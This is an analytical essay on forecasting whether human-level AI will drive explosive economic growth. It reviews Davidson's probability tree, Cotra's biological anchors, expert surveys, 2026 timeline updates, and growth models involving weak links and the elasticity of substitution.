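*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, discusses AI systems that help build their own successors. Over time this might produce an "intelligence explosion", which could greatly speed up technological progress and ordinary production. Growth might then build up in much less than the two decades allowed for in the 2021 tree.

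### Joint and conditional odds

Davidson's 30 percent is an overall probability. Using it as the growth link, in place of 60 percent, would reduce the estimate from 28 percent to under 15 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is harder to classify. In their introduction, they put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by the end of the century at about even, which is a joint probability. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the same review, also gives a joint probability.

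But in the closing discussion of their review (July 2024 version), Erdil and Besiroglu write that explosive growth is about as likely as not *if* AI can do nearly all the work people do. They also consider conditional probabilities below 20 percent unreasonably low. In a footnote, they write that the review does not argue for the unconditional view, although they themselves find it plausible.

Later readers have to choose between the two versions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports odds of roughly 50 percent *if* AI that can broadly substitute for human labour is developed. This version differs from the introduction but agrees with the discussion, so calling it a mistake would be unfair.

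If "about even" means exactly 50 percent, the two versions can both be true only if the AI is certain to arrive, because 0.5 = P(AI) × 0.5 only when P(AI) is 1. A looser reading allows some doubt about arrival. A 90 percent chance of the AI and a 55 percent chance of an explosion given the AI multiply to just under 50 percent, and most people would call both 50 and 55 percent about even. The chance that the AI arrives still has to be very high. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate about explosive growth, one participant gives about an 80 percent chance that AI will match human abilities this century. At 80 percent, the chance of an explosion given the AI would have to be 62.5 percent for the joint probability to reach 50 percent. If that conditional chance were 50 percent, the joint probability would be 40 percent.

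The choice also determines whether Erdil and Besiroglu look more or less confident than Davidson. Their joint figure of about 50 percent is well above his 27 percent, but their conditional figure, also about 50 percent, is below his 60 percent. It is lower even though their definition of explosive growth is easier to meet, because it doesn't require the growth to last ten years. Someone who accepts Davidson's 45 percent for the arrival link can't accept their joint figure, since two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is alone.

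Epoch AI's later *AI and explosive growth redux* calls large accelerations in growth more plausible than its authors had previously thought, but it recommends only moderate confidence and rejects the view that explosive growth is almost certain.

### What the reviewers said

Davidson lists eight reviews by economists and others who read the report before publication. The economist Ben Jones disagreed most sharply about the probabilities, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. Jones had co-written a paper on how bottlenecks could limit the effect of AI on growth. He declined to give a number, but called 30 percent growth "very unlikely" and thought Davidson's probability was substantially too high.

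Part of Jones's objection concerns the historical argument. Growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, but that ratio depends on a poorly known starting rate. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and nobody takes that as evidence that 300 percent growth is possible. Jones thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

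Davidson accepted that this weakens the argument, but replied that the same reasoning in 1600 would have ruled out today's growth. That seems a fair answer to someone who rules out 30 percent growth, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a 3 percent and a 30 percent probability of such growth.

They also disagreed about how far AI could raise output before the remaining human tasks held it back. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson's answer was a fourfold rise. Results like these depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another in production. When σ is below 1 and a share s of tasks stays as it was while the rest become limitless, output is multiplied by

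s^(σ / (σ − 1))

With s = 0.5 and σ = 2/3, which Davidson took to be a standard value, the formula gives 0.5^(−2), or 4. To get 1.5, σ would have to be about 0.37.

At 30 percent growth a year, output would take a little over five years to rise fourfold and about a year and a half to rise by 50 percent. Either rise could produce a year of explosive growth if automation happened quickly enough, but neither is large enough for the ten years that Davidson's 30 percent refers to, which require output to rise almost fourteenfold. AI would also have to do other things that people value, and he suggested robots for construction work and research into making lives much longer.

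Jones also expected resistance from workers and business owners who stood to lose from such rapid change. Doctors and lawyers might try to block AI services, and governments would be slow to replace unionised staff. Davidson agreed that this could cause long delays but did not think it would prevent explosive growth permanently. If a single region automated its economy, others would probably follow, or that region would eventually produce most of the world's output. But a delay past 2100 would affect a forecast for that date as much as a permanent block would.

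The two came closest to agreeing on how long explosive growth might last. Jones first imagined 25 years of it, which would make people roughly a thousand times richer (about 700 times at 30 percent annual growth). A century of it would multiply incomes by about 250 billion. He found a limited period, "like a decade", more plausible. Since Appendix G requires only a little over ten years, some of the disagreement was about duration rather than probability. We can't tell how much, because a shorter period could be more plausible than "very unlikely" and still be improbable.

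Another reviewer, the economist Anton Korinek, suggested that an economy of AI systems might grow by 30 percent a year while the human economy it traded with grew more slowly. In his reply to Jones, Davidson thought that such growth could last longer than 30 percent growth in human consumption. Whether it counted as explosive growth would depend on whether statisticians included what the AI systems produced for one another.

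## The chance that human-level AI arrives in time

Davidson's 45 percent for the arrival link was a 2021 estimate of the chance that a virtual worker would arrive by 2080. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the figure now looks too low. How much too low depends on what has to arrive, because forecasters use "human-level AI" for at least five different events, some of which could come many years before others.

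### What has to arrive

Surveys of AI researchers use the strictest definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is possible, so they can be met even if employers have not bought the machines.

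Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually leave out physical work. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The virtual worker in Davidson's growth report is nearly the same, but is defined by the tasks a top human worker could do remotely.

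Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth rather than by its abilities. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she and her colleagues did so partly to avoid arguments about whether an AI has feelings or has to be a single program. She accepted that this made the definition less concrete. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, rather than on the growth rate.

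These definitions differ a lot. Suppose an AI can do all remote work as well as the best people and for less money, but robots are no better than today's. The AI can write software, prepare accounts and design a bridge, but it can't build the bridge or lift a patient out of bed.

| Event | Has it arrived? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | No | The AI cannot do physical tasks |
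| Full automation of labour | No | Many occupations are partly or wholly physical |
| AGI for cognitive tasks | Yes | The definition leaves out physical work |
| Virtual worker | Yes | The AI can do everything a remote worker can |
| Transformative AI | Unclear | It depends on how fast the economy would grow |

AI that can do only remote work would not be human-level, since much of the work people do is physical. A forecaster who starts from the probability of remote-only AI therefore has to account for robotics. One way is to multiply by the probability that capable robots follow in time. If remote-only AI has a 75 percent chance of arriving and robots would follow in 80 percent of those cases, the chance of both is 60 percent. The forecaster can instead include the doubt about robots in the probability that AI leads to explosive growth, but must then leave it out of the probability that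 AI arrives, to avoid counting it twice.

### Counting growth twice

Using a forecast of transformative AI as the arrival link counts doubts about growth twice. Suppose a forecaster gives AI that can do nearly all human work a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, and thinks growth would then speed up tenfold in half of those cases. Ignoring other routes, the chance of transformative AI in the literal sense is 30 percent, since an AI that left growth at 5 percent wouldn't qualify. Multiplying this 30 percent by the 50 percent growth link would give 15 percent, half of the forecaster's own estimate.

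A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake of taking the 60 percent for a forecast of transformative AI and leaving out the conditional probability of explosive growth. That would double the forecaster's estimate.

Cotra's calculation includes almost nothing about growth, although her definition suggests that her figures already account for it. The calculation estimates when a developer could afford enough computing power to train a "transformative model", a single AI system that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it. Cotra based the model's required size on a "virtual human" that could do remote work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person, and she assumed that this would be enough for tenfold growth. The calculation has no term for shortages of raw materials, slow construction or regulation of the finished technology. Epoch AI's *Grokking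 “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, a summary of her report, similarly suggests that she would have used the same method with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI.

Her model's output is therefore best understood as a forecast of ability, so multiplying it by a growth link is legitimate. Using it as a forecast of growth would assume without argument that a virtual human is sufficient for explosive growth, which is what the growth link is used to assess.

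The separation isn't perfect. Cotra lowered the required computing power somewhat because an AI might transform the economy without matching people at everything, and that is partly a judgement about growth. Even once computing power is affordable, developers might lack suitable training data, which would delay AI's arrival. Alternatively, a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before anyone could train a single general one. Cotra thought these doubts were considerable but smaller than the uncertainty inside the forecasting model, whose estimates of the computing power required span about 22 orders of magnitude.

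### Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters had compared computers with brains since at least the 1990s. They typically predicted that human-level AI would arrive when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this too early, because developers must also find the program to run on such a computer. Her 2020 draft report added an estimate of the cost of this search, which developers call training.

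The calculation begins with the brain, whose synapses, the connections between neurons, each fire about once a second. Cotra's central estimate treats each firing as one to ten arithmetic operations, which makes roughly 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. She then lowered this figure by a factor of ten because a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a brain, and raised it by a factor of about a hundred because human designs are often worse than nature's, as cameras still are compared with eyes. Her median model therefore performs ten times as many operations a second as the brain.

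The amount of training such a model needs is much harder to estimate. Cotra used six comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
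| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same kind of network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same kind of network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

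The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are far too low. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse, measured by how long a person would take to absorb the same data. It might be seconds for answering a simple question and years for running a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

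She then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. She capped each trend, limiting spending, for example, to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

If algorithms also take two and a half years to double in efficiency, the three trends together give 13 doublings a decade, an increase of about 8,000-fold. Once spending reaches its limit, the pace falls to eight doublings a decade, or about 250-fold. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000. Developers would cover that difference in about 13 years at the faster pace and about 21 years at the slower one. This is why such wide uncertainty about training still led to a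 forecast that mostly fell within this century.

The model gave an 8 percent chance that the computing power would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra's low, best and high estimates for 2080, the deadline in Davidson's tree, were 40, 70 and 90 percent.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's final distribution is too narrow because she entered single numbers for the affordability trends, which leaves out her uncertainty about them. Her results also depend heavily on those trends. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept her training requirements but replaced other inputs with forecasts from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

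### A forecast from the history of failure

Davidson's semi-informative prior uses almost no information about AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. Each year, this person learns how much effort researchers have made and that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson asked how likely AGI should seem to this person now.

A simple answer comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Unfortunately, it also implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but allowed a much lower starting chance. In his version, the chance of success in the next trial is

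1 / (N + n / v)

Here 1/N is the chance that the first trial succeeds, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows that if the first-trial chance is 1 in 100, then 100 failures reduce the estimate to 1 in 200 when v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when v is 10.

Davidson mostly set v to 1, and his central value for N was 300. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for the next year was 1/364, or about 0.27 percent. When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next k years simplifies to

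k / (N + n + k − 1)

The probability that human-level AI arrives is 16/379, or about 4 percent, for the 16 years to 2036, and 60/423, or about 14 percent, for the 60 years to 2080. The 2080 probability falls to 5 percent if N is 1,000 and rises to 27 percent if N is 100.

Davidson's full estimates for 2080 were 4 percent (low), 15 percent (central) and 30 percent (high). They are close to these simple estimates, although he also counted increases in researchers' work and computing power as trials, which raises the probability, and allowed a 10 to 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible, which lowers it. He based the first-trial chance on other ambitious technologies, inventions that changed society and famous mathematical conjectures, and different comparisons would have given quite different results.

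The method was a reasonable check in 2021 on forecasts that relied on a detailed theory of AI, but it is a poor one now. After 70 years without AGI, the central formula gives a probability of about 13 percent by 2080, slightly less than it gave in 2020, because it counts the six additional years without AGI but ignores the progress AI made in them. Davidson listed this among the method's weaknesses. He also warned that the result barely changes with small changes in the definition of AGI, so the method is of little use for comparing the chance of a virtual worker with that of a machine that can do every job.

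### Two questions for AI researchers

The third input to Davidson's tree came from a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The answers of researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence imply about a 60 percent chance of it by 2080, while the answers of those asked about full automation of labour imply about a 30 percent chance by then.

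These answers are inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, because a job consists of tasks. Full automation should therefore be possible at least as early as high-level machine intelligence. The change of wording halved the probability, perhaps because the researchers thought of harder examples when asked about occupations, or because they had real workplaces in mind and allowed for slow adoption. The 45 percent that Davidson took from the survey is a compromise between two incompatible answers, so it is weak evidence for any particular number.

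Later surveys gave earlier dates, but the answers to the two questions still conflicted. According to a table from Epoch AI, the 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 74 percent by 2100. When Grace and colleagues repeated both questions in late 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not give the same chance of full automation until 2116. Those answers are now three years old, which is a long time in this field.

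### Where forecasts stand in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the survey's unusually exact definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

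The remote-only AI described earlier would pass this test. An AI that cost four times as much as a human would pass too, although few employers would want it. If running costs halved every year, even a fivefold cost gap between AI and humans would close in a little over two years.

The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But the question was when AGI would come *if* it came before 2100. More precisely, it was when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, if they ever did so before 2100. Both groups gave a median probability of 80 percent that this would happen. To get an overall probability for a given year, we have to multiply by 0.8:

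| By | Experts' probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40 percent, not 50. The overall median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' 2047 needs the same correction. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

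The estimate here is the overall probability that human-level AI arrives by 2080. It must be between 60 and 80 percent, and linear interpolation between the 2065 and 2100 estimates gives 69 percent.

Cotra and Davidson have also changed their views since the 2021 inputs. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and Epoch AI lists her 90 percent date as 2077. Davidson built a more detailed model of AI progress in 2023. *Monte Carlo analysis*, an undated page of results from running the model many times with inputs drawn from his beliefs, gives an 89 percent chance of "full economic automation" before 2100. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes the framework as covering the automation of cognitive tasks, so "full economic automation" here is closer to a virtual worker than to full automation of labour, which would include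 physical work.

Forecasters who specialise in AI often expect much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines "top-expert-dominating AI" as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasters' medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's timelines slightly earlier again. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots forecasts from well-known researchers, company leaders and the Metaculus platform on a scale that runs only from 2026 to 2046. People who repeatedly publish AI forecasts are probably more impressed by AI than most experts are, so their agreement may be weaker evidence for early dates than it seems.

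These forecasts also change direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) followed a group of forecasters and found that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. These shifts matter less than they seem to for the probability that human-level AI arrives in time. Someone whose median moves from 2035 to 2032 may not change their probability for 2080 at all, because that probability depends mainly on how likely they think a long delay is, which is hard to infer from a median date.

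### What current AI can already do

By late 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have repeatedly done better than forecasters expected. The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's May survey, the median expert expected the best result by the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open.

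Cotra, who now works at METR, also found that she had underestimated AI. About a month after making her forecasts for 2026, she called those for software "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). By the middle of the year she thought AI had also disproved her prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes this case as more ambiguous than she had first assumed.

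This is strong evidence about AGI for cognitive tasks and the virtual worker, but it doesn't show that either has arrived. Work in mathematics and software is unusually easy to check, which helps in training an AI and measuring its success. A virtual worker would also have to manage a difficult client, or run a project for months without an exact definition of success. Experts in 2026 still gave AGI a one in five chance of not arriving this century, although they answered before some of the year's largest advances in mathematics.

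The evidence for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour is more indirect. A system that proves theorems can't repair a roof, but it might help engineers design a machine that can. Cotra's odds for 2026 reflect this difference. According to a summary of her January post on Planned Obsolescence, she gave top-human-expert-dominating AI a 5 percent chance of arriving that year and self-sufficient AI, which could sustain itself without people, a 2.5 percent chance.

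World growth is still about 3 percent, so it gives no evidence that current AI systems are transformative in the literal sense of being able to produce growth of 20 to 30 percent. But slow adoption could hide some of their effect.

### A present range for each definition

A defensible range for the probability of AGI on cognitive tasks by 2080 is 65 to 90 percent. The expert panel's answers imply about 69 percent, and a forecaster who goes much lower would need a reason the panel missed to expect a long stall. The upper end is close to Cotra's 2022 view. A higher estimate would imply a very small chance that AGI is delayed past 2080 by war, strict regulation or some human ability that proves unexpectedly hard to automate.

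The probability for the virtual worker should be slightly lower, perhaps 60 to 85 percent, because it has to match top workers rather than the 90th percentile, on any remote task rather than 90 percent of them, and at a price employers would pay. Even the bottom of this range is above Davidson's 2021 estimate of 45 percent. He gave some weight to a method that ignores progress in AI, and that progress has been fast.

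If capable robots followed by 2080 in 75 to 90 percent of the cases with a virtual worker, the chance of AI that can do both cognitive and physical work by then would be 45 to 77 percent. The 75 and 90 percent figures are judgements. They are fairly high because most forecasts put the virtual worker decades before 2080, and because AI systems that do research without tiring could speed up robotics. They are below 100 percent because someone would still have to build, test and pay for an enormous number of machines.

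| Event by 2080 | Range for the arrival link |
|---|---|
| AGI for cognitive tasks | 65 to 90% |
| Virtual worker | 60 to 85% |
| Human-level AI, including physical work | 45 to 75% |
| High-level machine intelligence or full automation of labour | 40 to 75% |
| Transformative AI, defined by growth | None, because it already includes the growth link |

High-level machine intelligence and full automation have a slightly lower minimum than human-level AI because they require *every* task or job, while human-level AI requires only nearly all of them. The researchers' 2023 answers about full automation suggest a probability closer to a third by 2080. Anyone who finds the question about full automation more natural than the one about tasks could reasonably choose a probability below 40 percent.

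These ranges allow for disasters that stop AI development, but Davidson's 45 percent did not. He explained in a reply to a reader that his probabilities assume civilisation does not collapse from any cause. Someone who estimated the chance that human-level AI arrives in time on that assumption, and gave collapse a 5 percent chance, would have to multiply the estimate by 0.95, which lowers 60 percent to 57 percent.

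The deadline matters about as much. If growth built up faster than Davidson allowed for, AI could arrive after 2080 and still be in time. Extending the same straight line through the expert panel's answers gives a 77 percent chance of human-level AI by 2095, compared with 69 percent by 2080.

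## Whether human-level AI would make growth explode

If human-level AI arrives in time, the rest of the forecast depends on the growth link, the probability that growth then passes 30 percent a year. No economy has ever had machines that could do nearly all the work people do, so this probability has to come mostly from economic theory. The theoretical argument has five steps:

1. Human-level AI lets capital, such as machines and computers, replace labour.
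2. Capital and technology can then both rise with output, because people can spend part of any extra output on more machines and more research.
3. Returns to these inputs together are increasing. Doubling the machines roughly doubles output, and better technology raises it further.
4. Growth therefore accelerates.
5. Nothing stops the acceleration before growth reaches 30 percent a year.

Few economists dispute the mathematical result that growth would explode in an economy where machines can do everything. They disagree about how much a small remainder of human work would slow growth, and about what else might run short first.

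### What changes when machines replace workers

In today's economy, output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L):

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is about a third, roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26 percent, because the new machines have no extra workers to run them. The number of workers doesn't rise with output, so the economy can't grow for long just by adding machines. With a constant workforce, long-run growth is g_A / (1 − α), where g_A is the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, output grows by 2 percent.

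If a machine can do anything a worker can, the limit set by labour disappears, and the equation becomes approximately

Y = A × K

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A in this equation as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate s × A − d. Output can keep growing at that rate even if technology never improves, and growth speeds up if A rises.

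But the growth rate could still be modest. Suppose people invest 25 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Growth of 30 percent then requires A = 1.4, meaning that each dollar of machinery produces $1.40 of output a year. Today a dollar of capital produces about 40 cents, even with human workers to help. At 40 cents, growth would be only 5 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be for 30 percent growth without better technology. Their condition is

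cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

One estimate puts the cost of enough computing hardware to match a human brain at about $15,000. At that price, the economy would have to invest 20 percent of its output for growth to explode, which is a normal rate for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as much computing as the estimate assumes, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

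Leaving out the cost of robots is a more serious problem. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each in 2015, and adding that much to the cost of every AI worker would raise the required investment to about 83 percent of output. Many AI workers would not need a body, and mass production would make robots cheaper. Even so, expensive robots could easily keep growth below 30 percent unless technology also improved.

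### Increasing returns when ideas get harder to find

Technology improves through research, and a standard equation for this is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Now let Y = A × K^α again, but with α covering every input that people can buy more of when output rises. If they spend fixed shares of output on capital and research, the feedback works as follows:

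1. Capital stays in proportion to output, so K rises in line with A^(1/(1−α)).
2. Research effort rises at the same rate, so R^λ rises in line with A^(λ/(1−α)).
3. Dividing by A^φ, the growth rate of technology changes in line with A^(λ/(1−α) − φ).

If that last exponent is positive, better technology leads to faster improvement in technology. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore

α + λ/φ > 1

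In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States, so α has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. While production still needs human workers, α is about 0.33 and α + λ/φ is 0.65, so growth doesn't accelerate even if machines do all the research. Once machines also do all the production, natural resources are the main input that people can't make more of. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, which puts α at about 0.95 and the sum at 1.27.

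This answers much of the objection that ideas are getting harder to find, since Bloom's estimate already accounts for that trend. Even if λ/φ were only 0.1, the sum would be 1.05. Erdil and Besiroglu rate it "very unlikely" that unexpectedly difficult research would prevent explosive growth, partly because cheap AI workers could produce such growth without research.

If technology instead kept improving at 1.33 percent a year, full automation with a 5 percent share for natural resources would raise long-run growth from 2 percent to about 27 percent (1.33 / 0.05), just short of the threshold. The economy would approach that rate only gradually.

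Growth can accelerate even if machines don't replace people completely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Ben Jones (who reviewed Davidson's report) and Charles Jones model AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In one version of their model, people still do part of the work in both production and research, and growth accelerates when ξ / (1 − α) is greater than φ, where ξ is the exponent on capital in research. With φ = 3, for example, α = 0.8 and ξ = 0.7 would be enough, but α = 0.6 and ξ = 0.9 would not.

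Trammell and Korinek work through many such cases. In the table, "runaway" means that output grows toward infinity as a finite date approaches, until something outside the model stops it.

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | Machines improve at a steady rate | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Production only | Natural resources keep a fixed share of income | Higher but constant |
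| Research only | Ideas get harder to find quickly (φ > λ) | Somewhat higher |
| Research only | Ideas get harder to find slowly (φ < λ) | Runaway |
| Research only | Adding researchers helps only up to a limit | Somewhat higher |
| Research only | Each innovation soon destroys the profits of the last | Could rise or fall |
| Production and research | Almost any | Runaway |

The results for research alone vary so much because estimates of λ/φ vary. The estimate for the whole economy is about a third. It rises to about three fifths when adjusted for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded, a problem that AI developers could avoid by copying their best system. The estimate is about 5 for computer chips and seems to be above 1 for AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy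 in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years.

That simulation depends on the returns to AI research staying close to their recent level. Trammell and Korinek suggest they might not, because researchers may need information that only the wider economy can generate, such as how a new machine performs in thousands of factories. Even a very large number of AI scientists would then have to wait for that information.

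### When a tenth of the work stays human

Human-level AI in this forecast can do nearly all the work people do. The tasks it can't do could matter a great deal if other work is useless without them. Economists call such tasks "weak links".

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5 and all tasks are equally important, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task done, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. Start with one unit of every task, so that output is 1. Now suppose that AI makes 90 percent of tasks free, so that people can have unlimited amounts of them. The reciprocal of an unlimited amount is zero, so only the other tenth of tasks still counts:

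- If workers stay where they were, there is still one unit of each human task. Output is 1 / (0.1 × 1), or 10.
- If all workers move to the human tasks, each of these gets ten times as many workers. Output is 1 / (0.1 × 1/10), or 100.

In general, if a share f of tasks still needs people, output rises by a factor of f^(σ/(σ−1)) when workers stay put and f^(1/(σ−1)) when they all move. At 30 percent growth a year, a tenfold rise in output takes 8.8 years and a hundredfold rise takes 17.6. The results for a 10 percent human remainder are very sensitive to σ:

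| σ | Rise in output if workers stay | Years at 30% growth | Rise in output if workers move | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 4 | 27 times | 13 |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 9 | 100 times | 18 |
| 0.67 | 100 times | 18 | 1,000 times | 26 |

Davidson's probability tree requires output per person to grow explosively for more than ten years, a rise of almost fourteenfold. With σ at 0.5, the economy falls short if no workers move to the human tasks, but output would rise fourteenfold if the share of workers doing those tasks rose from 10 percent to 14 percent. A definition that requires only one year of 30 percent growth is much easier to meet, and the economy in every row of the table could meet it.

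These are upper limits, and they don't show how quickly output would rise. A hundredfold rise spread over 40 years is only 12 percent growth a year. The limits also assume unlimited automated work, which AI would not provide. If AI instead made the automated tasks a hundred times as plentiful, and all workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise 53-fold rather than 100-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold case to argue that explosive growth is possible even if AI leaves some important work to people. They took their range for σ from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour overall, which run from 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates are probably too high for how easily one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms automate more tasks, so capital can replace labour fairly easily even if tasks can't replace one another.

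Epoch AI's economic simulation, GATE, also uses a fairly high value, equivalent to a σ of about 0.6. In its default run, growth can pass 20 percent once 30 percent of tasks are automated, and 30 percent once about 50 to 70 percent of tasks are automated. A lower σ would delay most of that acceleration until the last tasks were automated.

Weak links may also explain why centuries of automation haven't already caused an explosion. If σ is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year produces about 2 percent growth. Growth of 30 percent would require automating about 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

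### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how much weak links limit growth. Their model treats the economy as a large set of essential tasks, with σ set to 0.3. Either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms use whichever costs less. People improve slowly at their tasks and machines improve faster, so automating a task helps mainly by speeding up later improvement in it.

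To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list tasks in several industries and estimate how much of each task machines did at various dates. In American private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They found that machines had improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

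Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Weak links can limit how much even extreme automation raises output. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which earns about a third of national income. Output would rise by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, and by half with σ at 0.5. This calculation assumes that people stay in their current jobs, so it leaves out gains from moving office workers into physical work. Still, it is a good reason not to apply a growth estimate conditional on human-level AI to a virtual worker without robots.

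To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to their model, where it improves both machines and people. Research uses part of the economy's output, so automation speeds it up too. They set λ/φ at one third, population growth at 1 percent a year and investment at 20 percent of output, then ran the model with two rates of machine improvement. The first is the rate seen in private business. The second applies the computer industry's rate to all machines, which then improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

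| Tasks that always need people | Progress as in private business | Progress as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% growth in 2075, explosion much later | Infinite output before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | 2.5% growth in 2075, eventually about 19% | Infinite output before 2060 |
| 3 percent | 2.5% growth in 2075, eventually about 0.5% | No infinite output, and growth eventually slows |

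At private-business speed, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. In the computer version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. These figures come from a March 2026 draft in which Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a critical response from July, quotes 13 percent for 2040, so they may have revised the figures before releasing the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

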